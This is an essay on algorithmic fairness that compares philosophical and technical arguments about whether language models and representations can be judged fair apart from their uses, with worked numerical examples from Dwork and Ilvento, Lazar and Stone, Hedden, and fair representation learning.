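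Suppose an employer bids to show a job advert to 80% of qualified people, women and men alike. A shop that sells household goods bids for 50% of the women and 10% of the men, because more of the women are likely to buy. The page has one advert space, and the shop always outbids the employer. A qualified woman sees the job advert with probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.8, or 40%, while a qualified man sees it with probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.8, or 72%, even though the employer treated women and men identically. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that it is debatable whether the shop's commercial reason makes its bidding fair.

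The employer could respond by bidding more for women in general, which may make the overall rates equal for women and men. But if the shop is mainly after new mothers and keeps outbidding everyone for them, the extra job adverts will go to women without children. Mothers will still see few, and an audit by gender would not reveal the problem.

Dwork and Ilvento describe a better fix, in which the website first picks an advertiser at random and then applies only that advertiser's rule. If it picks the employer three times in four, 60% of qualified women and 60% of qualified men see the job advert. However, the website shows fewer adverts this way. For 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, the expected total falls from 172 to 135.

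A group criterion can also fail when nobody has much reason to complain. Suppose every woman has a 75% chance of passing a company's screening, while half the men have a 100% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two such companies, about 94% of the women pass at least one screening, but only 87.5% of the men do. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the second application brings individuals' chances closer together, and they treat the failure as something of a technicality.

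For language models, Anthis and colleagues mention chatbots that pass requests to image generators. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of historical European and American soldiers and politicians, nearly all of whom had been white men, and outsiders struggled to tell how the text of a request had led to the image. Cases like this are a good reason to test the whole system. They are weaker support for calling a fair general-purpose model "impossible", because Dwork and Ilvento also prove that parts that look unfair can form a fair system.

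### What "impossible" means here

Anthis and colleagues call fairness across a general-purpose model's uses "impossible" in some places and "intractable" or "infeasible" in others, which are different claims. The theorem about populations is a logical result, but it only rules out a guarantee for every conceivable population.

Much of the rest of the argument is about how much work testing would take. Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model in 50 uses and 20 countries, and to compare people by five characteristics with two values each. The characteristics make 32 combinations, so there are 32,000 cases to check, and each may need its own standard of fair treatment. A new use would add another 640. Even a long list of good results would not quite prove that a model is fair in all its uses, since one clearly unfair result would refute the claim. Universal fairness is therefore very hard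 to establish, but a model could still be fair in all its uses even if nobody could verify it.

Unlike the other difficulties, that of changing one task without disturbing others depends on the engineering methods available when the claim was made. Research by Hall and colleagues suggests that this difficulty may be less severe than the claim assumes. They trained a small model to score each step of another model's written reasoning for bias, using questions designed to elicit stereotypes. The main model then answered each new question 32 times, and answers with fairer reasoning counted for more in a vote. Without retraining, the same scorer narrowed gaps between groups in three quite different tasks: predicting reoffending, moderating comments and identifying occupations from biographies. In the biographies, the gender gap shrank by more than 20%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

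However, most of each gap often remained. All three tasks also had a fixed set of possible answers, unlike a task such as writing a bedtime story. And the method chooses among a model's answers, so it improves the system without changing the model. The results are evidence that one fairness measure can help in several uses at once, but they fall well short of showing fairness in all of them.

Anthis and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that new frameworks might overcome the obstacles. "Impossibility" in the title is therefore too strong for most of what the paper shows. *Dubious Debiasing* made a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that no one could give a language model a general "stamp" or "certificate" of fairness.

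### Fairness in most uses, or a threshold in each

Few people would insist on perfect fairness in every use, and Anthis and colleagues leave open how far a model could partly satisfy the criteria. One could instead ask for fairness in most uses, but whether a model meets that standard depends on how one counts. A model could be fair in 95 uses out of 100 and still be unfair in important ones such as hiring and lending. Counting individual outputs is worse, since a million harmless bedtime stories would outweigh a thousand wrongly rejected applicants.

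A minimum standard in each use avoids that problem. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of up to five percentage points between the interview rates of women and men. The theorem still rules out a guarantee for every conceivable population, because Town C is conceivable, but the regulator only needs to consider real towns. Under the certificate rule, the gap in interview rates equals the gap between the shares of women and men who hold the certificate, which an employer can calculate from the list of applicants. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) suggests regulation of roughly this kind, with minimum fairness requirements and audits for both general-purpose models and the tools people build on them. Some researchers hope to secure approximate fairness in advance by altering a model's representations, as *Fair Representation* (2021) proposes for unknown tasks.

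The same model will often pass a fairness threshold with some prompts and fail it with others. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small open model write about Christian and Muslim women and men, and counted how often the text contained stereotyped words. The rate for the worst-affected group was 23% when the model continued stories and 4% when it wrote memos from a personnel department. With a limit of 5%, the model fails on stories and passes on memos. They conclude that the evaluator's choice of prompt determines the verdict. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one verdict on the model, but less of a problem if each use has its own standard, since a model may well be acceptable for only one of the two uses.

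### Whether people could meet the same standard

The theorem about populations applies to any rule that gives each person a yes or no, whether or not a computer is involved. This includes a university's entry requirements, and Lechner and colleagues use admissions as an example.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a related limit for all decision rules. Suppose an employer has less information about women than about men, so that even the best possible rule misjudges 10% of women but only 2% of men. If there are equal numbers of each, the lowest possible overall error rate is 6%. The women's rate can't go below 10%, so the employer can equalize the rates only by raising the men's to 10%. That raises the overall rate to 10% without helping the women. A human panel with the same information would face the same choice.

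A standard that no human institution could meet is probably not what people mean by "fair". People call a judge fair without asking how that judge would do in every court. They mean, roughly, that the judge pays attention to what matters in each case and is willing to listen to objections. A language model might be fair in a similar sense if its responses reliably suited each new use. No theorem rules this out, so whether a model does this has to be tested. *Dubious Debiasing* comes close to making this comparison when it likens a language model to a human worker who can do many kinds of tasks, and it accepts that the problem of differing populations is not specific to language models.

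There are still reasons to be stricter with a model than with a judge. A court has a jurisdiction, and an auditor can test a tool that predicts reoffending on the people of one county, but a general-purpose model has no such defined population. Its mistakes can also affect the same person repeatedly, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* warns. Suppose a capable woman applies to ten employers, each of which has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model in the same way and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in five. For real employers, the chance is somewhere between these two.

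The comparison with people counts against the strong claim, that a model cannot be fair because it would fail in some imaginable population. It barely weakens the modest claim, because nobody certifies a manager as fair in every job and every country, and an employer would be right to ignore such a certificate.

Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in particular contexts with the people affected, using AI to extend this to more contexts, and having developers share information about how people really use their models. Recent work has mostly accepted that fairness depends on context and turned to what should be done about it. *Disclosure and Evaluation* sets out procedures for the companies involved rather than prescribing fair outcomes for general-purpose models. Vladimirova and colleagues reply directly to Anthis and colleagues, arguing that if fairness varies between contexts,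 standard reports of how each test was done become more important, because people need comparable evidence about how a model's behaviour varies. This is a fair point, but one that Anthis and colleagues would probably accept.

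## The case that a model can be unjust before anyone uses it

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (*Noûs*, 2024), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model can be unjust because it performs worse for systematically disadvantaged groups, whatever its downstream effects. They call this standard "predictive justice". It allows some moral criticism of a model before anyone has identified its uses, which a critic who judges the model by those uses would have to do first.

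Lazar places the view between those of "minimalists", who want engineers to concentrate on performance and leave social costs to policy-makers, and "maximalists", who think the task is to make societies just, not only algorithms. Lazar and Stone hold that engineers have a limited moral duty, which concerns how well a model predicts for different groups.

### The principle

According to Lazar's handout for a 2023 conference talk, a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without "a disproportionate decline" in its performance for systematically advantaged ones.

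Suppose a company trains a model to predict which applicants will do a job well, in a line of work where women are disadvantaged. The percentages below are invented, and show how often a model's predictions are right for women and for men.

| Model the company releases | Best alternative for women | Result under the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 80% women, 90% men | 86% women, 89% men | Unjust |
| 80% women, 90% men | None better for women | Passes |
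| 80% women, 90% men | 82% women, 70% men | Probably passes |
| 85% women, 85% men | 88% women, 85% men | Unjust |

Three of the rows show the same model with the same ten-point gap. When accuracy of 86% for women and 89% for men was attainable, the company could have made 60 fewer mistakes about every 1,000 women while making 10 more about every 1,000 men. When no improvement was possible, the principle gives no reason to object to the gap. Passing doesn't prove that the model is just, though, because "only if" states a necessary condition.

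The principle doesn't require equality, either. The 86% model still does better for men. Under the principle's wording, a model that is equally accurate for everyone is also unjust if its makers could have done better for women without doing worse for men. The principle doesn't protect men in the same way.

This one-sidedness follows from the reasons behind the principle. Lazar and Stone think sensors, censuses, medical research and computer vision work better for advantaged people because their makers treat those people as the normal case. Poor representation of everyone else results from injustice and helps sustain it. Developers therefore owe disadvantaged groups some repair for the past, and have a duty not to take part in or contribute to the habits of thought that keep the injustice going.

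The duty not to contribute to injustice fits poorly with a theory that sets downstream effects aside, because a model that nobody uses doesn't sustain any injustice. The duty not to take part in it fits better, since someone who laughs along at a sexist joke may do wrong even if others would have enjoyed the joke just as much without them.

### Avoidability, cause and power

How unjust a model is depends most directly on the size of the avoidable shortfall. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) describes one way such a shortfall arises. If the data about a minority differ a lot from the data about the majority, a model that is too simple may fit the majority and misjudge the minority. Engineers can include more examples from the minority in training so that errors about the minority count for more, and the model may do no worse for the majority.

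Other gaps remain even when a model is as good as it can be for every subgroup. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), such a model generally doesn't perform equally well for all of them, because the best attainable result depends on the data, which differ between groups. If a disease causes one clear symptom in men and several vague ones in women, even the best model for predicting it from symptoms will be right more often about men.

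A new blood test might close that gap, however, so the principle's implications depend on what "could improve" includes. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) hold that algorithmic interventions can't fix differences in performance between groups when institutions use predictions to decide about people. If they are right, engineers can seldom get from 80% to 86% by adjusting the training alone, and will need better data. That data may cost millions, but the principle mentions only losses to advantaged groups. Taken literally, it implies that any model is unjust if enough money could improve it. A sensible version would excuse developers from unreasonable costs, but then whether a model is unjust would depend partly on its developer's budget.

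The cause of a gap matters too. Lazar and Stone consider a gap less serious if it has an innocent statistical cause, and more serious if its cause is unjust. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works less well for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) explain the role of background injustice by imagining the same model in two societies, with the same gap between groups. The gap is more troubling in the society that treats the disadvantaged group worse.

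Lazar and Stone's remaining factor is the power of whoever endorses the model. They think it is worse for a state to endorse a predictively unjust model than for an individual to do so, and worse for a big technology company than for a small contractor. But this makes it harder to locate the injustice in the model itself, because a student and a government could endorse identical copies of a model, and only the endorsements would differ. Barocas and colleagues could agree that the government acts worse, because endorsing a model is an action. Lazar and Stone's best answer is that power affects how serious the wrong is, but the fault that makes the endorsement wrong was already in the model.

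Loi and colleagues agree that such gaps matter morally, but think Lazar and Stone's principle is incomplete. They compare two systems for directing police patrols. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other locates violent crimes with cameras spread evenly across a city. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents bear more of the mistakes. The predictive system still seems less fair, and the principle doesn't explain why, because both systems operate in the same unjust society.

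Loi and colleagues explain that camera footage would still be good evidence of crime in a society without that injustice, while past crime locations would mostly lose their value as evidence, except in places such as busy stations. The same test could apply to hiring, where a career break might predict poor job ratings only because managers hold motherhood against women. This objection shows that the principle is incomplete, though it could still be a necessary condition. Loi and colleagues' own test also takes use into account, since they want extra caution when someone proposes to punish people based on evidence that fails it.

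### Why predictions need their own standard

Lazar and Stone accept that just outcomes and procedures matter more than predictive justice, but they give three reasons for keeping it separate. The most interesting is a worry about circularity. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and explains that a model gave her a 60% chance of repaying. That justifies the refusal only if 60% is a real estimate of that chance. If the engineers had judged the model by whether it led to the right loans, the score would already depend on a view about who should get a loan, so using it to justify the refusal would be circular.

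They also fear that engineers will start building predictive models to support political ends, which may bypass the democratic process. An engineer who quietly adds ten points to every woman's score may do some good, but has also made a decision that belongs to the bank or to lawmakers.

To reduce the circularity, Lazar and Stone propose testing a model over a range of reasonable thresholds. In the earlier lending example, the bank's threshold was 0.84 at one interest rate and 0.70 at another. If the model makes avoidable mistakes about women at every threshold in between, the complaint against it holds whichever interest rate the bank chooses. This test can't remove the circularity altogether, because an evaluator has to know that the model is for loans to say which thresholds are reasonable.

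*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) gives a more abstract argument for judging the fairness of predictions and decisions by separate standards. Beigang points out that only predictions can be accurate and only decisions have an expected utility, so mixing these properties up is a category mistake. Beigang thinks moral properties divide in the same way. On this view, those who reserve fairness for decisions are the ones making a category mistake. The argument is only an analogy, though, since some criticisms, such as "careless", apply to both predictions and decisions.

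Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, rejects the debate about whether people can make algorithms fair, because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. If that is right, it is harder to argue that a gap in accuracy helps to sustain injustice. The argument from repair still holds, because it depends on how the gap arose.

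### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden also judges the algorithm itself, but is much more lenient about gaps in performance. Hedden allows that a predictive algorithm could be perfectly fair even if people use its predictions for "blatantly nefarious" purposes, or only to satisfy their curiosity. To find out which statistical criteria fairness requires, Hedden looks for an obviously fair algorithm and checks which criteria it violates.

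In Hedden's case, everyone is randomly given a coin and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have a 0.75 coin and 8 have a 0.125 coin. In room B, 10 people have a 0.6 coin and 10 have a 0.4 coin. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

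| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 | 10 |
| Heads that the algorithm calls tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tails that the algorithm calls heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, and no other method could be expected to predict as accurately. Yet its predictions are correct for 80% of the people in room A and only 60% of those in room B, because more of room B's coins have a nearly even chance of heads and are therefore hard to predict. The yes-or-no predictions violate independence, separation and sufficiency, even though half the coins in each room land heads. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration of the scores must hold, meaning that a score of x corresponds to a chance x of heads in either room. Hedden concludes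 that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

Hedden anticipates the objection that an algorithm can't be unfair if nobody acts on it. Anyone who raises it concedes that the coin algorithm is fair. When people do act on predictions, Hedden finds it more natural to blame the decisions. Any fairness requirement on predictions should apply whether or not anyone uses them. One could also attach prizes to the predictions without making the algorithm unfair to anyone because of the room they are in.

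Lazar and Stone agree with Hedden that the original case contains no injustice. An innocent statistical fact explains the gap, nothing is at stake, and neither room has a history of oppression. But they think the game would begin to seem unfair if it went on under the same conditions with benefits and burdens attached, and more so if one room were already disadvantaged. They disagree with what Hedden concludes from the case because, in their view, his abstraction removes the features that cause injustice in real cases.

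Suppose each correct prediction wins the person £10, and everyone keeps the same coin and room for 100 rounds. People in room A will win about £800 each on average, and people in room B about £600. Many would call that arrangement unfair. But nobody could use the labels to improve the predictions for room B, so the algorithm satisfies Lazar and Stone's own principle. The complaint must be about the prizes or keeping people in the same rooms. The two sides therefore disagree less about the algorithm itself than they seem to.

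Hedden grants that room membership in his coin example, unlike gender, doesn't influence people's features or behaviour, and that real groups with equal outcome rates probably have similar distributions of risk. The example therefore refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular gap between women and men has an innocent explanation. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a similar reply, that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

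### Whether an estimate can wrong somebody

To explain how there could be injustice when nobody has done anything to anyone, Lazar links predictive justice to "doxastic wrong", the idea that people can wrong others by what they believe about them. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) introduce this idea through the hurt people feel when those they love believe the worst about them, and they count doxastic wronging among the evident wrongs of racism and sexism.

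Hedden mentions a real case that philosophers often discuss. In 1995, the African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and asked for her coat. Many people think her assumption that he worked there was objectionable even before she acted on it.

Beigang gives an example in which the belief does no harm. An employer thinks women are incapable of hard work and marks a female applicant down for it. She gets the job anyway because her qualifications are much better than her male rival's. The outcome is right, but the employer's reasoning is still open to criticism. A model that lowered every woman's score by a few points could have the same fault without changing who got the job. Beigang denies that algorithms literally have beliefs, but thinks their estimates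 must meet the same demand to be unbiased.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that beliefs only appear to wrong people, although it accepts that some related ideas may be right. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people, but its argument may not help critics of models. It holds that credences, meaning degrees of confidence, can't wrong anyone, because adjusting a credence leaves an inquiry open while forming a belief closes it.

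A language model that gives "she" a probability of 0.70 after "The nurse said that" has something more like a credence than a belief. The choice of word is settled only when a rule picks one, and that rule belongs to the system. Doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone, is therefore weak support for judging the model alone. Lazar and Stone don't need it, since a thermometer that its makers tested only on men could also be an injustice to women, even though a thermometer has no beliefs.

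### Performance at what, and for whom

A more serious objection is that measuring performance requires choosing what to predict and which people to predict it for. If those choices amount to specifying a task, the measurement still depends on a task.

A model's accuracy depends on the pool of people it is applied to, just as the interview rates in the three towns did. Suppose the hiring model is right about 95% of women who hold a certain certificate and 65% of those who don't. If half the women in the pool hold it, the model's accuracy for women is 80%. In a town where four in five women hold it, the accuracy is 89%. The 80% figure therefore describes the model together with a particular population.

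What a model is trained to predict matters even more. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, discuss a hospital that wants to treat the patients who need it most and measures need by past spending on treatment. Poor patients spend less than wealthy ones who are equally ill. A model could predict spending equally well for both groups and still understate how ill the poor patients are. Beigang adds that calling an estimate biased assumes there is a truth that people can find out, which is contentious for concepts such as race and gender.

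The best reply is to accept this point but add that a target and a population are only part of a task, because they leave open what anyone will do with the prediction. An avoidable error, like the one in the hiring scores that missed 20 capable women, affects every use that relies on the prediction, so a critic can judge the model before knowing how it will be used. That judgment still depends on some context, but it goes further than Barocas and colleagues allow.

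The reply works less well for free text. The one measure of performance that applies to all text is how well a model predicts the next token, and a better score may not be better for women. If a collection of text refers to nine in ten nurses as "she", a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.90 predicts that text better than one that gives it 0.50, but it also writes more stereotyped stories. It is also unclear what "performance for women" means for a chatbot. It could mean how well the chatbot serves women who write to it, or how accurately it writes about women.

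A defender of this view could use several measures, much as Lazar and Stone use several thresholds. These might include counts of wrong pronouns in hospital notes, mistakes in answers about women's symptoms, and misread requests from female users. If developers could have built a model that did better for women on all of these and no worse for men, nobody needs to decide which measure matters most. But if the alternative gives better medical answers and worse notes, someone has to decide how much each matters, and that will depend on what people use the model for.

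Even a long list of such measures would cover only mistakes, and a thousand stories in which every nurse is a woman may contain no mistake about anybody. Lazar and Stone mention "other representational models" besides predictive ones, so they may intend a wider theory, but a principle about performance hardly applies to stereotypes in fiction. The principle is also more modest than some engineers' attempts to guarantee fair results through a model's representations, because it includes no guarantee about results.

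### Fairness for models, justice for allocations

Some of this dispute is about words. Kuppler and colleagues propose using "fairness" for prediction algorithms and "justice" for the rules by which institutions allocate goods. In their example, a bank lends to the applicants with the highest predicted chance of repaying, which they regard as a defensible rule based on what applicants deserve, but the algorithm underestimates women's chances. They call the resulting decision just but unfair, where "just" describes only the bank's rule. That description is uncomfortable because some women lose loans they deserved under that rule.

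Scantamburlo and colleagues use "fair" in almost the opposite way, for the whole decision system and not the prediction.

| | A fault in the predictions | A fault in the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Kuppler and colleagues | Unfair | Unjust |
| Beigang | Predictively unfair | Allocatively unfair |
| Lazar and Stone | Predictively unjust | Unjust in outcome or procedure |
| Bothmann and colleagues | Statistically discriminative | Unfair |

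These authors could agree on every fact in the bank's case and still disagree about whether to call the model unfair. No experiment would settle that disagreement, but an evaluator can avoid it by naming the specific fault.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms, including one about which groups can claim that a model is unfair to them. Kuppler and colleagues define "error fairness" as the requirement that prediction errors are independent of all of a person's features, so a model that systematically misjudged left-handed people would be unfair. They point out that someone who needs a public agency's help often can't go elsewhere. Lazar and Stone's principle protects only systematically disadvantaged groups, which presumably don't include left-handed people.

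Error fairness is also so strict that the best possible algorithm fails it in Hedden's rooms. The score minus the outcome is −0.25 or 0.75 for someone with a 0.75 coin, and −0.4 or 0.6 for someone with a 0.6 coin, so the errors depend on the coin. Kuppler and colleagues suggest measuring unfairness by R², the share of the variation in errors that a regression on people's features can explain. The average error for each kind of coin is zero, so R² is zero and the same algorithm passes by this measure. They admit that perfect error fairness may be impossible and treat it as something to aim for.

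The most practically important disagreement is about what developers owe. A developer who releases the 80% and 90% model, and honestly reports those figures and whatever else a decision-maker needs, has done much of what Scantamburlo and colleagues ask of developers. If the developer could have reached 86% and 89% at reasonable cost, Lazar and Stone would say that the developer still owed women a better model, even if every employer who bought the released model interviewed everyone.

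## The case that fairness can be built into a model

Some engineers have aimed for a guarantee about the decisions that an employer or a bank will make with a model, which is more than Lazar and Stone's principle offers. They try to remove gender from a model's representations so completely that nobody who works from those representations alone can favour one gender on average. If they succeed, an evaluator can establish this for every later use that relies only on the representations, before anyone has chosen one.

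### Removing gender from a representation

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes an arrangement in which an impartial party, such as a regulator, converts each person's record into a new representation. A vendor, such as a bank, then makes decisions from the representation without seeing the record.

Their method assigns each person to one of a fixed number of typical profiles, called "prototypes". The closer a person's record is to a prototype, the more likely the person is to be assigned to it. Training adjusts the prototypes toward three goals: women and men should be equally likely to be assigned to each prototype, the prototypes should preserve as much other information as possible, and they should predict a known outcome well. The engineer sets the weight of each goal.

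The first goal is the fairness condition. With A for gender and Z for the prototype, it requires

P(Z = k | A = woman) = P(Z = k | A = man) for every prototype k.

A person's prototype, Z, is statistically independent of their group, A. Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men are at prototype 1, 50% of each at prototype 2, and 30% of each at prototype 3. An employer who interviews everyone at prototype 1 interviews 20% of each group. If the employer also interviews everyone at prototype 2, both figures rise to 70%.

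The same holds for any rule. Let D be a decision that depends on Z alone, perhaps with some chance involved. For either gender a,

P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σₖ P(D = 1 | Z = k) × P(Z = k | A = a).

The first factor is the same for women and men because the decision-maker sees only Z. The second is the same because Z is independent of A. So the sums are equal, which means D satisfies independence.

This proof holds whatever the decision is about and whether or not the decision-maker means well. It is therefore a good reply to Barocas and colleagues, who think it is meaningless to ask whether an embedding is fair until someone names a task. Zemel and colleagues hope that such a representation could serve "to turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". A fair representation also has practical appeal. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation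 Learning*, imagine a company in which several teams want to use the same customer data. Without a fair representation, the company has to audit every model the teams train.

Barocas and colleagues could use their example of careful and careless hiring to answer that equal decision rates are not the same as fairness, and Zemel and colleagues agree. The proof therefore establishes a statistical property that does not depend on the task, but this property is at most part of what fairness requires.

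The guarantee also fails if the vendor knows anything else about the applicants. Lechner and colleagues construct an example with two features. In a version with women and men, half of each group has the first feature and half has the second, but every woman has both or neither, while every man has exactly one. Neither feature reveals anything about gender on its own, but together they reveal every applicant's gender. If two companies each sold a representation containing a different one of these features, neither representation would reveal gender, but a vendor who bought both could reject every woman.

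Generated text poses another difficulty, because choosing a pronoun is also a decision. If a tool for writing handover notes works only from a representation that is independent of the nurse's gender, it must write "he" as often about women as about men. It will then get some pronouns wrong, whether Daniel's or those of the women on the ward. The guarantee holds for every task, but people will want it only for some. A lender may want decisions made without information about gender, but a hospital does not want its handover notes written that way.

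### Why equal decision rates rule out equal error rates

Independence often conflicts with separation, the requirement of equal error rates. Suppose 50% of the men who apply for a job would do it well, but only 30% of the women, perhaps because few women could take the training course. Let t be the share of capable applicants whom the employer hires, and f the share of the other applicants whom the employer hires. Separation requires t and f to be the same for women and men. The employer then hires 0.5t + 0.5f of the men and 0.3t + 0.7f of the women. Independence requires these rates to be equal:

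0.5t + 0.5f = 0.3t + 0.7f

0.2t = 0.2f

t = f

The employer now hires capable and incapable people at the same rate, so the decision is no better than a lottery at identifying who would do the job well. For any two outcome rates p and q, the same algebra gives (p − q)(t − f) = 0. A yes-or-no decision can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the outcome is equally common in both groups (p = q) or the decision gives no information about the outcome (t = f).

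A fair representation guarantees independence, meaning that decisions based on it select each group at the same rate. When the groups' outcome rates differ, any useful decision based on it must therefore violate separation, which requires equal error rates across groups. For example, an employer choosing from 100 men and 100 women might hire 40 of each, taking capable people first.

| | Women | Men |
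|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 30 | 50 |
| Hires among them | 30 (100%) | 40 (80%) |
| Other applicants | 70 | 50 |
| Hires among them | 10 (14%) | 0 (0%) |
| All hires | 40 | 40 |

The hiring rates are equal, but ten capable men lose jobs they would have got if they had been women. Whether that is unfair depends partly on why fewer women are capable of the job, and no representation includes that information.

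A representation also cannot guarantee sufficiency for every decision unless the outcome is equally common in both groups. Lechner and colleagues point out that every representation allows the rule "hire everyone". Under that rule, 50% of the men hired and 30% of the women hired would do the job well, and this difference violates sufficiency.

An engineer could try to guarantee separation, meaning equal error rates across groups, instead of independence. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues considered third parties whose aims are not known in advance, and gave each of several fairness criteria, including equal error rates, its own training objective. But error rates depend on the true outcome, which differs between tasks. Suppose a representation held enough information to predict perfectly who would repay a loan and who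 would do a certain job well. A bank could then lend only to people who would do the job well. To guarantee separation, that rule would need equal error rates for women and men in predicting repayment, and the repayment prediction would need equal error rates in predicting job performance. Lechner and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, both conditions hold only if each outcome is equally common among women and men.

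Their theorem assumes perfect prediction, which real representations don't allow, so approximate guarantees remain possible. *Fair Representation* shows that a representation can meet seven group criteria exactly if the outcome is equally common in both groups, and approximately if it isn't. The size of the difference in outcome rates matters a great deal. If error rates are equal in the example above, the gap in hiring rates is 0.2 × (t − f), where t is the share of capable applicants hired and f is the share of the others hired. An employer who hires 75% of capable applicants and 25% of the others has a gap of ten percentage points. Halving the gap while keeping error rates equal would mean hiring, say, 60% and 35%, which is a much worse way to choose staff. If outcome rates were only two points apart, the original policy would produce a gap of one point, and few people would worry about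 the conflict.

Even the value of removing information depends on who will use the representation. Lechner and colleagues prove that removing a feature can never give a malicious employer more scope to discriminate, or a fair-minded employer more scope to be both fair and accurate. For example, removing years of experience may stop a malicious employer from screening out mothers, but it may also stop a fair-minded one from finding capable women who lack the usual certificate.

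### Guarantees in practice

Pouget and colleagues tested how well existing methods work when the task changes. They used five methods to train representations on census records of about 184,000 people in California. Each method learned from one task, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. They then used the same representations for four other tasks about earnings and employment. They did the same with hospital records, comparing patients over and under 60.

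All five methods did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the one used in training, and much worse on tasks that had little to do with it. With the hospital records, some supposedly fair representations led to larger gaps between the age groups than ordinary classifiers trained without regard to fairness. This is consistent with the proof, which requires exact independence. These methods achieved it only roughly, so a classifier trained for a new task could use whatever information about the group remained.

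Pouget and colleagues also describe a representation that shrinks to a single yes-or-no prediction for its training task. It can score well on that task for both fairness and accuracy while containing almost nothing another team could use, so researchers who test it only on that task will not notice the problem.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest recent guarantee. The user chooses a confidence level and a maximum gap in decision rates between women and men. The method trains a representation on most of the data, then trains a second model, the adversary, to predict each person's gender from that representation. No decision based on the representation can have a larger gap than the best possible predictor of gender. If that predictor labels 54% of women and 50% of men as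 women, every decision has a gap of four points or less. The method then runs the adversary on the remaining data and calculates an upper limit for the gap. If the limit is above the user's maximum, the method reports that it found no solution.

Luo and colleagues tested this on census data, setting the maximum gap at values between 4 and 16 percentage points and requiring 90% confidence. They trained 20 representations for each setting. The gap stayed below the maximum in at least 90% of cases, even when the later task was to guess gender. Most of the six older methods they compared exceeded the maximum more often. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Fair Learning* that, on tables, text and images, most of the improvement in fairness remained when they trained new predictors on the same representations.

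These results are better than a sceptic would expect from the 2024 tests, but the guarantee has conditions. Luo and colleagues assume that future applicants come from the same population as the training data, and that their adversary is close to the best possible guesser. They leave changes in people's features or in the make-up of the groups for later work. A regulator could therefore certify a representation for yes-or-no decisions without knowing what the decisions will be, but would need to know roughly whom they will affect. The employer in Town B, where few women hold the certificate, could not rely on a guarantee from Town A.

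### Fragile glass and unfair models

Limiting the gaps between groups in yes-or-no decisions does little about a model that writes a thousand stories in which every nurse is a woman. A philosophical argument for judging the model itself fits that case better. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls such a property a disposition, and notes that an object seems able to have one whatever it actually does. A model might likewise be unfair because of what it would write if asked, even before anyone asks it to.

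On the simplest account, an object is fragile if it would break when struck. The encyclopedia gives two well-known counterexamples, both with close parallels in language models. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. A model behind a filter that deletes every sexist sentence is like the wrapped glass. The second example is a styrofoam dish that makes a noise when struck. Someone nearby hates the sound and would tear the dish apart on hearing it, so the dish would break if struck, yet it isn't fragile. A model that writes sexist jokes only because a company instructs it to in the system prompt is like the dish.

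The two examples suggest a way to separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of the system around it. Some philosophers reject them, saying that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. On that view, a filtered model would not be disposed to produce sexist text, and the filter would be part of what an evaluator judges. Both sides can still agree that the wrapped glass differs from a steel cup, and that a model that needs the filter differs from one that doesn't.

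Calling a model unfair in this sense also requires some idea of how often it would have to produce unfair text. Almost any language model will write something sexist if the prompt is contrived enough. Manley and Wasserman (2008) discuss a similar problem in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*. In their example, a concrete block that can survive almost any fall isn't fragile, even though it shatters if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force. They propose that an object has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases.

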